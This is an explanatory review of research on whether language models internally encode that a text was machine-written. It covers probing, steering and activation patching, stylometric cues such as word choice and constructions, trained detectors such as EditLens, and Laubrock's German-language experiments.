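# Do language models internally represent whether a text was machine written?

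## What would it mean for a model to represent that a text was machine written?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. People use these models to write and, increasingly, to read, for example to grade essays or decide which of two answers is better. Much of what the models read is machine-written, meaning that a language model produced the wording. Such text differs statistically from human writing, so a model that reads it may carry information about the text's origin in its internal computation. Researchers look for that information with interpretability methods, which examine what goes on inside a network, and with stylometry, the statistical study of writing style.

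To say that a model "represents" authorship can mean several things, and one example is enough to pull them apart. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used summaries of 119 chapters from German textbooks in biology, psychology and business administration. Each chapter has two summaries, the one in the textbook, which a person wrote, and one by ChatGPT. Suppose a model reads one such pair and marks both for quality, giving the person's summary seven out of ten and the machine's eight. (The marks are invented; Laubrock asked models about authorship only.) Someone who suspects that authorship played a part could be making any of four claims:

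1. Authorship is *encoded*. From the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading, a simple classifier can work out which summary the machine wrote.
2. The model *reports* it. Asked who wrote each summary, it answers correctly.
3. Authorship *affects the score*. At equal quality, the machine's summary would still get the higher mark.
4. The effect is *removable*. Someone can change the model or the prompt so that the extra mark disappears, and the model still tells a good summary from a bad one.

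A model can encode whether a text was machine written without reporting it correctly. In all six models Laubrock tested, classifiers on the activations separated human-written summaries from AI-written ones well. But when the assistant version of Qwen3 8B, one of the six, was asked whether a person or an AI had written a summary, its answers were no better than chance. A model can also encode this information and still grade a summary on coverage alone.

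Correct reports of authorship are limited evidence that a model represents it. Laubrock's second corpus contains 300 short chat messages, 239 of them written by AI, so a model that always answers "AI" would be right 80 percent of the time without distinguishing the two kinds of text. If a model's answers do vary with authorship over many unlabelled texts, the activations that produced those answers must have contained information about authorship, but the information may have been present only there, and only because someone asked. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) studied whether models notice that someone else has put words into their side of a conversation, and found signs that the mechanism behind explicit reports runs on an "as-needed" basis, just before the model gives its verdict. A model grading summaries gives no verdict on authorship, so it could fail to compute authorship while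 grading even if it reports it perfectly when asked.

An effect on the score can also arise without the other two, in either of two ways. A label such as "written by an AI" may change the score even if the words themselves contain no sign of their source. Authorship is then *stated* rather than *inferred* from the text. Or the model may give higher scores to predictable phrasing, which the machine's summary happens to have more of. The score then depends on the source at equal quality, although nothing in the model represents "a machine wrote this". This second case makes it harder to identify an authorship representation, because a classifier would still find an authorship signal in the activations (the score itself is one) even though the model doesn't use authorship as such.

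Removability is a claim about what an engineer can do, and it can fail even where the other three hold. If the activations that carry authorship also carry fluency or organisation, deleting them may spoil the model's judgment of quality along with the bias. (How often LLM judges, models that score text, do favour machine-written text is a question for experiments on judges.)

### What happens when a model reads

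A model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of several dozen *layers*. At each token position it keeps a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. This running sum is called the *residual stream*, and in most of the experiments on authorship, researchers read or alter it.

Each position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. If a prompt presents a summary and then asks who wrote it, the question can't affect how the model processes the summary. The model computes its answer from the vector at the last position after the final layer, so information about the summary can affect the answer only if later positions draw on it. Information can therefore be easy to detect at the summary's positions and still play no part in the answer.

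A *base model* is trained only to predict text. Developers then train it further, usually first on example dialogues and then on signals about which answers are better, to produce a *post-trained model*, the assistant that people talk to. Researchers can compare the two models to see whether a behaviour appeared during this further training.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

A *linear probe* is the simple classifier of the first claim. Write h for the vector at some layer and position. The probe computes

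P(machine) = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher fits w and b on texts with known authors and tests the probe on texts it has not met. The model itself stays as it was.

A cruder recipe needs no fitting. Average the activations over the machine-written texts, average them over the human ones, and subtract:

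v = mean(h, machine) − mean(h, human)

This *difference-of-means direction* points from the typical human text to the typical machine text. (A sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as many features with few active at once, looks for meaningful directions without using labels at all.)

*Steering* adds such a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The size of α sets how strong the push is, and its sign sets whether the push is toward "machine" or away from it. If pushing toward "machine" raises the score of a human-written summary, that is some evidence that the score depends on the direction.

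*Activation patching* uses activations that a model actually produced. In the basic form described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs the model on one input, stores some activations, then overwrites the corresponding ones during a run on a different input and checks how the output changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which a researcher stores one component's activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserts them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now completes the sentence with "Paris", that component matters for recalling where landmarks are. The stored activations can also come from another version of the same model, for instance the base model instead of the post-trained one.

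Patching need not replace the whole vector. With a as the donor's activation, b as the recipient's, and v as a direction of length 1,

b′ = b + (v · a − v · b) v

This gives the recipient the donor's value along v and leaves everything else alone.

### AUC, d′ and perplexity

Probes and models both produce graded scores, and *AUC* measures how well those scores separate two classes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human-written one. Chance is 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that human-written texts tend to get the more machine-like scores.

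*Sensitivity*, written d′, puts the same information on a scale of standard deviations:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

Here z converts a probability into the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the area lies. The square root is there because AUC is based on the difference between two scores, one from a machine-written text and one from a human-written text. If the two groups' scores form bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres d′ apart, this difference has a standard deviation of √2, so the probability that the machine-written text scores higher is the share of the standard bell curve below d′/√2. For example, an AUC of 0.83 has a z of 0.954, and 0.954 × 1.414 gives a d′ of about 1.35. An AUC of 0.17 gives −1.35, the same separation with the order reversed.

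Laubrock's probes reached a median d′ of 1.35 on the short chat messages and 3.70 on the textbook summaries, where the maximum possible with 119 pairs is 3.73. The post-trained Qwen3 8B's answers on those summaries had a d′ of −0.02.

Laubrock computed d′ for the model's answers by scoring each text as the log probability of "AI" minus that of "human." Counting right and wrong answers would have shown very little, because in 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95 percent of the texts. Such a bias shifts the threshold between the two answers, but the scores may still tend to be higher for machine-written texts than for human-written ones, and d′ measures that difference.

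*Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gave the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gave four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the last token had instead had a probability of 1/1024, the perplexity would have been 16. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the same text can have a low perplexity under one model and a high perplexity under another.

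### Why a successful probe does not show use

A probe may learn the task by itself and owe little to how the model organises information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the input in full, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. To address this, they proposed a *control task*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict a word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

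A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The two did about equally well on the real tags, but the larger probe could have got most of its score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores *selectivity*. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, which is a good part of the reason to prefer linear probes.

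*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but criticises this design. It objects that the control gives every word a single tag, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb, so the ideal solver only memorises and the task looks little like language. Later work has kept the idea but adapted the control to the shortcut available in each dataset. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigned control labels by position in the chain of reasoning, because a state's position was the shortcut. With authorship, the obvious shortcut is the topic. Laubrock therefore kept all texts derived from the same human original on the same side of the train-test split, so that no probe was tested on a topic it had trained on. As a check, Laubrock also shuffled the authorship labels within those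 groups, and the probes' AUC fell to 0.50, which is chance.

A well-controlled probe shows that a model's activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for use in *Amnesic Probing* by removing information from BERT's activations. They fitted a linear classifier for some property of a word, projected the activations to remove the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this with new classifiers until none beat guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

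Probes could identify whether a word begins a phrase with 85.1 percent accuracy, compared with 59.3 percent for guessing. Removing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. Probes decoded fine-grained part of speech about as well, at 89.5 percent, but removing it reduced word-prediction accuracy to 12.3 percent. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was essentially unrelated to how much removing a property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

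Their controls matter as much as the main result, particularly for anyone who hopes to delete authorship from a judge. Removing part of speech meant deleting a set of directions, and deleting the same number of random directions cut word-prediction accuracy to 56.5 percent, so a fair part of the damage had nothing to do with grammar. Removing the grammatical relations between words took 738 directions and left accuracy at 7.1 percent, but deleting 738 random directions did nearly as much harm, leaving it at 12.3 percent. In these experiments, "unused" means only that the model doesn't use the information after the layer where the researchers intervened. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

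*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for directions that predict when a model will give in and change its answer, and found that statistical significance was a poor guide to whether a direction affected behaviour. Removing a direction with a probe score of 0.632, well above its chance baseline, changed no behaviour. Removing one that scored 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers, but by only 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but a probe for authorship that is merely better than chance gives no reason to expect an effect on scores.

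### Why steering can mislead too

Steering tests whether a model uses a property by pushing its activations along a direction and checking whether the output changes. A steering experiment that fails or backfires does not show that the model doesn't use the property, because the direction that best detects a property is often a poor one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a family of directions for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best probe was not the best steering direction, and directions closer to the difference of means steered better. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, the difference-of-means direction separated the cases best, but an average of several probes gave control over the output, so there is no fixed rule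 for choosing a steering direction. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found 15 pairs of model and concept in which a direction detected the concept well but pushed the model the opposite way when added.

A successful intervention can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that changing it would change the output, but it is zero for every input the network actually receives.

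Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that mixes the first two values equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch leaves the third value, which normally determines the output, unchanged. Instead, it uses the difference between the two inputs in the disconnected first value to change the dormant second value. The usual reading would still be that the patch has found where the network stores its input.

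The same thing can happen in a real model. GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, can complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to somebody, where the right answer is "Mary". Makelov and colleagues used an optimiser to search one layer's feed-forward block for a direction that carries the order of the names. Patching along it cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, but patching the entire block, which contains that direction, strengthened the preference by 8 percent. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the cut shrank to 13.5 percent. Doing the same to a direction they found in the residual stream reduced its effect much less, from 140.7 to 127.5 percent, and they consider the residual stream less prone to the problem. This is somewhat reassuring for authorship research, which mostly studies the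 residual stream.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In the toy network, they apply the same test to the third hidden value, which everyone agrees is genuine. Part of that direction also has no effect on the output, and after removing that part, the patch from 5 into 1 yields 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject a genuine direction. They add that the GPT-2 patch flipped at most 4.2 percent of predictions, which they take to mean that the search found little.

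Their counterexample shows that the test fails as a general criterion, but it doesn't help explain the 46.7 percent, given what happens when one patches the whole block. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) returns to this comparison and interprets the effect of such a patch as one that the network itself does not produce. Whichever side is right about the word, it seems sensible to compare a patch along one direction with a patch of the full state at the same place. Even the full patch is limited, since *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves that patching one place at a time can miss interactions between places.

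Laubrock also explains that in authorship research, steering can reproduce a model's existing behaviour while adding very little evidence about its cause. Suppose the steering direction is the difference between the mean hidden states for human and machine texts at the last position, where the model produces its answer. If the answer depends roughly linearly on that state, steering along the direction must reproduce whatever difference the answers already showed between the two kinds of text. Across 25 combinations of model, corpus and layer, the steering effect and the existing difference correlated at 0.91.

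### Three different targets

"Recognising AI text" covers three tasks: telling whether a person or a machine wrote a text, telling whether the model reading the text wrote it, and naming which of several models wrote it. If Qwen3 reads a chapter summary written by ChatGPT, the right answers are "machine", "not mine" and "ChatGPT". If the ChatGPT model that wrote the summary reads it instead, only the second answer changes, to "mine".

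Experiments can easily confuse recognizing one's own writing with recognizing machine writing in general. If a test of self-recognition includes only the model's own texts and human texts, the model can pass by detecting machine writing, and only texts by other models can rule that out. Conversely, a failure to detect machine writing can be mistaken for a failure of self-recognition. In pilot work for Laubrock's study, GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7 percent of its own chat messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14 percent of its own. But the models were asked whether a human or an AI had written each message, not whether they had written it themselves.

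*Know Thyself?* (2025) tested separately whether models could recognise their own text and whether they could name a text's author. The models did badly at both, even with hints about which models were candidates. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) argues that models have an internal ability to recognise their own text but don't show it when the texts are presented in one particular way. If so, this would be another case of a model encoding something it doesn't report.

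There is also some reason to think that models process these tasks differently. In Laubrock's study, post-training lowered the sensitivity of the models' human-or-machine answers by an average of 0.34 in d′. Laubrock notes that Ackerman and Panickssery had earlier found that post-training created the ability of models to recognize their own text. The two studies used different models and texts, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is enough to make it unsafe to treat a result on one target as evidence about another.

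## What separates machine-written from human-written text on the page?

Anything a model's activations encode about who wrote a text must come from the words in the text. Some of that information can be found by counting words and constructions, so a probe that does no better than a classifier using those counts may have picked up only surface style.

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) collected 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs and podcast transcripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to six models and prompted them to write 500 more words in the same style and tone. Each model's continuation can therefore be compared with the human-written second passage. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Llama 3, two of them base models.

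The researchers then counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. These are some of the largest differences for GPT-4o:

| Construction | Example | Rate (human = 1) | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | *Closing the book*, she sighed | 5.3 | 1.38 |
| "That" clause as subject | *That he lied* is clear | 2.6 | 0.77 |
| Nominalisation | *development*, *robustness* | 2.1 | 1.23 |
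| Phrasal coordination | *quick and quiet* | 1.9 | 0.81 |

Cohen's d is the average difference within the pairs, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. GPT-4o also used passives without an agent about half as often as people did. Its vocabulary differed even more from theirs. It used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and the word "tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of its passages. Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words are unremarkable in fiction. They stand out because the models also use them in news and academic prose.

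### Other kinds of cue

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words or characters. In the corpora used in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), the 4-gram "one of the most" occurs 2,787 times in the machine-written text and 870 times in the human text.

Researchers have long used *function words* such as "the", "of" and "but" to tell human authors apart, because their frequency depends less on the topic than the frequency of content words does. Their frequency also changes when a language model helps write or revise a text. When AI rewrote personal narratives in *Voice Under Revision* (2026), function words and vocabulary measures changed most. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays people wrote with a language model had 50 percent fewer pronouns and 33 percent more adjectives than essays they wrote alone.

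Vocabulary diversity is a more awkward cue, because studies disagree about its direction. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared about 5,000 human texts with 40,000 by eight open-weight models. The average machine-written text was two standard deviations above the human average in lexical diversity, and one standard deviation above it in entropy, which measures how evenly a text spreads its words:

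H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is word i's share of the text. Four words used equally often give an H of 1.39. If one of them takes up 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, H falls to 0.94.

*Literary Non-Style*, however, finds that people use a larger vocabulary than models do. Both results can be true if the first is about single texts and the second is about whole collections. A model may rarely repeat a word within one text but still use the same words across many texts, as GPT-4o did with "tapestry".

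Machine-written text tends to consist of likely words, so detectors such as DetectGPT and Binoculars use a language model's probabilities to spot it. However, *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) reports that recent models also write many unlikely word sequences. The study compared replies from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, with paraphrases made by translating each reply into Japanese and back. For those nine, the originals nearly always had more word pairs that never occur in a reference corpus, and a higher perplexity under a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Some of that gap is an artefact, because translation favours common wording, but the nine models' essays also contained more rare sequences than students' essays.

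Perplexity depends on the model used to measure it, so the same reply may well have low perplexity under a large neural network and high perplexity under a table of three-word sequences.

Clark and colleagues also counted inanimate subjects paired with verbs that normally need a living subject, as in "the time objection misunderstands how service actually functions", from an essay by Kimi K2.5. Texts from all nine frontier and near-frontier models contained more of these than the human comparison texts did.

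### From counts to a verdict

A stylometric classifier combines such cues into one number. A common form has the same formula as a linear probe, with counts in place of activations:

P(machine) = σ(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a cue, expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below the average of the training texts. The fitting procedure chooses the weights β that best predict the known authors. Suppose a 400-word summary contains four participial clauses and eight personal pronouns. All the numbers in this example are invented:

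| Cue | Summary | Average | SD | x | β | β × x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participial clauses per 1,000 words | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Different words in the first 100 | 76 | 70 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Personal pronouns per 1,000 words | 20 | 40 | 20 | −1.00 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

With β₀ at zero, the sum is 3.0 and σ(3.0) = 1/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95, so the classifier labels the summary machine-written. If an editor rewrites two of the participial clauses, their rate falls to the average, which lowers the sum to 1.5 and the probability to 0.82.

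Shan and colleagues fitted this kind of classifier with 14 cues and got 91.7 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the texts. It was 99.1 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B, but 79.5 percent for GPT-OSS 120B and 78.6 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. To see which cues mattered, they shuffled the values of one cue at a time, retrained, and measured how much accuracy fell. Lexical diversity was among the five most important cues in 13 of 14 combinations of genre and model, and entropy in 12. Mean sentence length, which people often mention, was neither important nor stable.

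A text's wording also indicates which model wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a neural classifier on replies from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the model behind 97.1 percent of new replies, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Shuffling the words in each reply hardly reduced its accuracy, so much of the signal lies in which words a model uses rather than their order. But accuracy stayed above 90 percent after another model had rephrased or translated the replies, so word choice can't be the only signal.

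### How a trained detector works

Stylometry requires someone to decide what to count, whereas a trained detector learns its cues from examples. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, built one for texts that a person wrote and an AI then edited. They took human texts from before 2022, had three models edit them under instructions that ranged from fixing mistakes to thorough rewriting, and also had the models write a fully AI-generated counterpart to each. For every pair of an original x and a new version y, they computed how far the text had moved:

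Δ(x, y) = 1 − similarity(x, y)

One of the two similarity measures compares *embeddings*, vectors that summarise a text's meaning. The other is the share of phrases in the new version that have a close match in the original. Three people who knew AI writing well judged which of two edits had changed the text more, and both measures matched their judgments moderately well.

Thai and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, to predict Δ from y alone, without the original. Its best possible prediction is the average Δ over all the originals that could have led to y, so it has to learn what traces AI editing usually leaves.

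EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2 percent accuracy, compared with 74.7 percent for the commercial detector GPTZero. It seems to respond to AI style rather than to editing itself. One AI edit raised the average score of a human text by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered that of an AI-generated text by only 0.05. When human experts edited AI-generated text, the score fell in 88.9 percent of cases. *MixDetect* (2026) assigns such scores to single words, and its totals for whole texts correlate with EditLens scores at 0.91 to 0.94.

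Shan and colleagues compared a smaller version of EditLens with their 14 cues. EditLens was better at separating human from AI-edited text, with an AUC of 0.97 against 0.80 for the cues, so it must use information that the cues miss. The cues were better at separating AI-edited from AI-generated text, with an AUC of 0.98 against 0.85 for EditLens.

EditLens shows that text contains information about whether a machine wrote it, and that a language model can learn to extract that information. Because EditLens was trained on labelled examples for this one purpose, its success is not evidence that language models represent authorship without such training.

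### How stable are the cues?

**Genre.** Reinhart and colleagues' classifiers usually separated human text from one model's text with 93 to 98 percent accuracy, even on a second corpus of mixed genres. Accuracy dropped sharply on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5 and by people, and classifiers trained on the Llama base models did no better than chance. This was a hard test because both the genre and the writing model had changed. Still, scientific prose seems difficult in general. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.65 for separating original papers from AI-modified ones by linguistic features. Some cues also reverse between genres, which matters for probes as well.

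Models keep much of their own style even when prompted to write differently. When Sun and colleagues asked four open models for plain text without lists or bold type, accuracy at telling their outputs apart fell only from 96.3 to 91.4 percent. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated individual reviewers, but each model's reviews still formed a separate cluster.

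Shan and colleagues found that AI-edited and AI-generated text differ from human writing in different ways. Compared with the human originals, AI-edited text had slightly higher lexical diversity (d = 0.24) but lower entropy (d = −0.28). The largest change was a drop in the share of content words (d = −3.10), a cue that contributes little to detecting AI-generated text. Other studies suggest that editing has the opposite effect on content words. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* describes AI-modified papers as denser in content words, and in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* even minimal edits added adjectives and removed pronouns. The studies differ in editing models and genres, so the direction of this change is not yet a reliable cue.

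**Model generations.** A cue can quickly become unreliable as models change, as the em dash shows. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) describes it as an informal hallmark of AI text. According to *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4.1 produced 9.10 em dashes per 1,000 words even when told to avoid them, while the newer GPT-5.4 produced 0.29. Llama models produced none in that test, so the hallmark was never universal.

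Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, had models write opening paragraphs for New York Times headlines. They measured the diversity of *lexical types*, classes of words that behave alike grammatically. Text from 2023 base models was more diverse than the journalists' writing, but text from newer instruction-tuned models was less diverse. The journalists' writing had hardly changed over time. A rule that treated greater diversity as a sign of machine writing would have worked on the older models and failed on the newer ones. The newer models differ in training and prompt as well as age, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Developers can also reverse a trend within months. Clark and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of features that make text hard to read.

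### Why assistant training would produce a style

A base model learns to imitate its training text, so it should write roughly as people do. In Reinhart and colleagues' data, the Llama base models used most constructions at close to human rates, while their instruction-tuned versions differed much more from human rates. A simple linear classifier could tell the base models' text from human text only about 75 percent of the time.

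Human ratings are one likely cause of the change, since developers train the model toward the replies that raters prefer. If raters favor a turn of phrase even slightly, training can make the model use it habitually. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) proposes this explanation for the "not X but Y" figure, but concedes that its data can't settle the question because they include no base models.

Newer training methods may affect models' writing differently. Developers now also reward models for correct answers in mathematics and programming, whether or not the solutions are pleasant to read. Clark and colleagues suspect that this favours compressed language, and tested the idea on a small Qwen model. They had the model turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences and penalised it for length. Each event had a shorter and a longer correct wording, for instance one without an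 optional "that" and one with it.

When nothing else kept the model close to its original behaviour, even the weakest length penalty made it choose the version without "that" over 98 percent of the time, whereas people's choices vary with context. The preference spread to phrases that had not occurred in training, such as "sure (that)", but to only one of four unrelated constructions. This shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar, but not that one caused the style of any commercial model.

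Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, disputes the role of post-training. Mahapatra argues that models write like formal explanatory documents, with many headings and lists, because people mostly ask assistants for explanations. This is probably partly right, but the evidence against post-training is weak. A comparison of four base models with their instruction-tuned versions found no statistically significant increase in stylistic divergence, although average divergence more than doubled in three of the four pairs. With so few pairs and such uneven features, a real effect could easily fail to reach significance.

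### Style without authorship

These cues can't establish who wrote a text. In the worked example, a human-written summary with the same three counts would also get a probability of 0.95. Reinhart and colleagues' classifier for all seven sources attributed 9.8 percent of the human passages to a model. This overlap may grow as people adopt the models' style. Words that ChatGPT tends to use, such as "delve" and "meticulous", have become more common in everyday conversation, according to Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026).

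Models can take on one another's style too. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, which now rival trained detectors, to name the developer behind AI-written stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93 percent of texts by Kimi K2.5. But for the later Kimi K3, Fable 5.2 and two other models attributed at least 89 percent of the texts to Claude, and noted the same dry wit as in Claude's own. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, which would explain the similarity.

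## Can authorship be read from a model's internal activations?

Authorship can be read from internal activations, at least in the open models that researchers have examined. In all six base models that Laubrock tested, and in their post-trained versions, linear probes separated machine-written from human-written texts far better than chance. But classifiers that only counted words did about as well, and a probe trained on newspaper articles tended to score human-written chat messages as more machine-like than machine-written ones. It is therefore unclear whether the probes detect anything more than style.

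### Laubrock's texts and probes

All three of Laubrock's corpora are in German. For the 300 chat messages, psychology students wrote short posts on current topics, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote messages on the same topics. The prompts placed the models in a private group chat with friends or family. For some messages, the models also saw other posts by the same student, and a later revision was meant to remove whatever students thought still sounded like AI. Laubrock then cut every message to its first 25 words so that length couldn't reveal the author. In a separate experiment, people could still tell the two kinds of messages apart fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82.

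Of the 103 newspaper segments, 38 are from 14 articles by a local journalist and 65 are machine-written. The journalist's articles probably never existed in digital form, so they are unlikely to be in any model's training data. A language model extracted each article's topic, key facts and length, and GPT-5.4 used this information to write new articles, some of them imitating the journalist's style. The 238 textbook summaries are the 119 pairs, each with one summary by a textbook author and one by ChatGPT.

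The models have between 4 and 12 billion parameters and belong to the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo and Apertus families. Each prompt contained a text, followed by the question of whether a human or an AI had written it. The main probes used activations from the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, at a layer two thirds of the way up the network.

A few hundred texts is a small training set when each text gives the probe thousands of numbers. With more numbers than texts, a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling of its training set, even a random one, so it has to be judged on new texts. Laubrock therefore penalised large weights and divided the sources (each human original with the texts derived from it) into ten parts, training each probe on nine and testing it on the tenth. With shuffled labels, performance under this procedure fell to chance.

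| Corpus | Texts | Median d′ of the probes | Range | Word n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 300 | 1.35 | 0.95–1.80 | d′ = 1.73 |
| Newspaper segments | 103 | 2.66 | 1.65–3.14 | AUC at least 0.99 |
| Textbook summaries | 238 | 3.70 | 2.36–3.73 | AUC at least 0.99 |

The medians correspond to AUCs of about 0.83, 0.97 and 0.996. So the typical probe did about as well on the chats as the human readers did.

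In the newspaper data, one journalist wrote all the human segments and GPT-5.4 wrote all the machine segments, so a probe could succeed by learning to distinguish this journalist from this model. Holding out whole articles doesn't fix this. The chats are better in this respect because their text comes from many students and two models.

The probes also used activations from the last position of a prompt that had just asked about authorship, so their success doesn't show that a model would compute the same information while doing something else, such as grading. Laubrock fitted other probes to the average activations over the text, which the later question can't affect. These also worked, with a d′ of 1.30 to 2.48 on the chats, depending on the model and layer. This is better evidence that models pick up information about authorship as they read, although the instruction before the text already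 mentions that either a human or an AI wrote it.

### How much of this is word choice?

Laubrock's most important baseline is a logistic regression on single words and pairs of words. It uses no language model, yet it reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chats, compared with 1.35 for the median probe. On the newspaper segments it was close to perfect, while the median probe was not. Some students wrote several messages, so the classifier might have benefited from recognising a student's habits, but its d′ did not fall when Laubrock held out whole authors instead of single messages (it was 1.79).

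A second baseline uses the model itself but stops before the first layer. A model begins by looking up a fixed vector for every token, the token's *input embedding*, which is the same whatever the surrounding words are. Write e(t) for the embedding of token t and f(t) for the share of the text's tokens that are t. A linear probe with weights w on the average embedding then computes

w · Σ f(t) e(t) = Σ f(t) [w · e(t)]

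Each token has a fixed score, w · e(t), and the text's score is the average over its tokens. This is a weighted word count, unaffected by order or context. It reached a d′ of 1.48 on the chats, so by this measure the layers above did little to make authorship easier to detect.

The layers do contribute, by carrying information about the text forward to the last position, which the main probes read. But that information may be just a summary of the writing style.

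The activations may hold more information about authorship than word counts do. The best probes on the text itself reached 2.48 on the chats, which is above the confidence interval for word n-grams (1.44 to 2.06). But 2.48 is the highest of many noisy values from different models and layers, so it is likely to be too high.

In the other relevant experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on news texts with correct authorship labels. The model's answers about the chats then correlated more strongly with a news probe fitted to the original model's activations (rank correlation 0.68) than with a word n-gram classifier trained on the same news (0.32). So the activations seem to distinguish human-written from machine-written news partly by features that word counts miss. Those features could still be stylistic, such as sentence rhythm or typical ways of opening a paragraph, which a model can register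 without a concept of machine authorship.

### A probe that reverses on another genre

A probe that finds a general representation of "a machine wrote this" in one kind of text should also work on another, perhaps less well. Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper segments, unchanged, to the chats. In the two Gemma 3 models the median d′ was −0.46, which is an AUC of about 0.37. In Qwen3 8B the values were −0.48 and −0.60. The direction from human to machine texts in the news was slightly opposed to the one in the chats, with a cosine of about −0.2 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one).

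Transfer in the other direction was weak but had the right sign, with probes trained on the chats reaching median d′ values of 0.37 to 0.87. Two cues are enough to make a signal reverse in one direction but not the other. In an invented example, machine-written news scores 2 points higher than human news on cue A and 0.5 points higher on cue B, while machine-written chats score 1 point lower than human chats on A and 1 point higher on B. A simple classifier weights each cue by the difference between the two groups, divided by the cue's variance within them.

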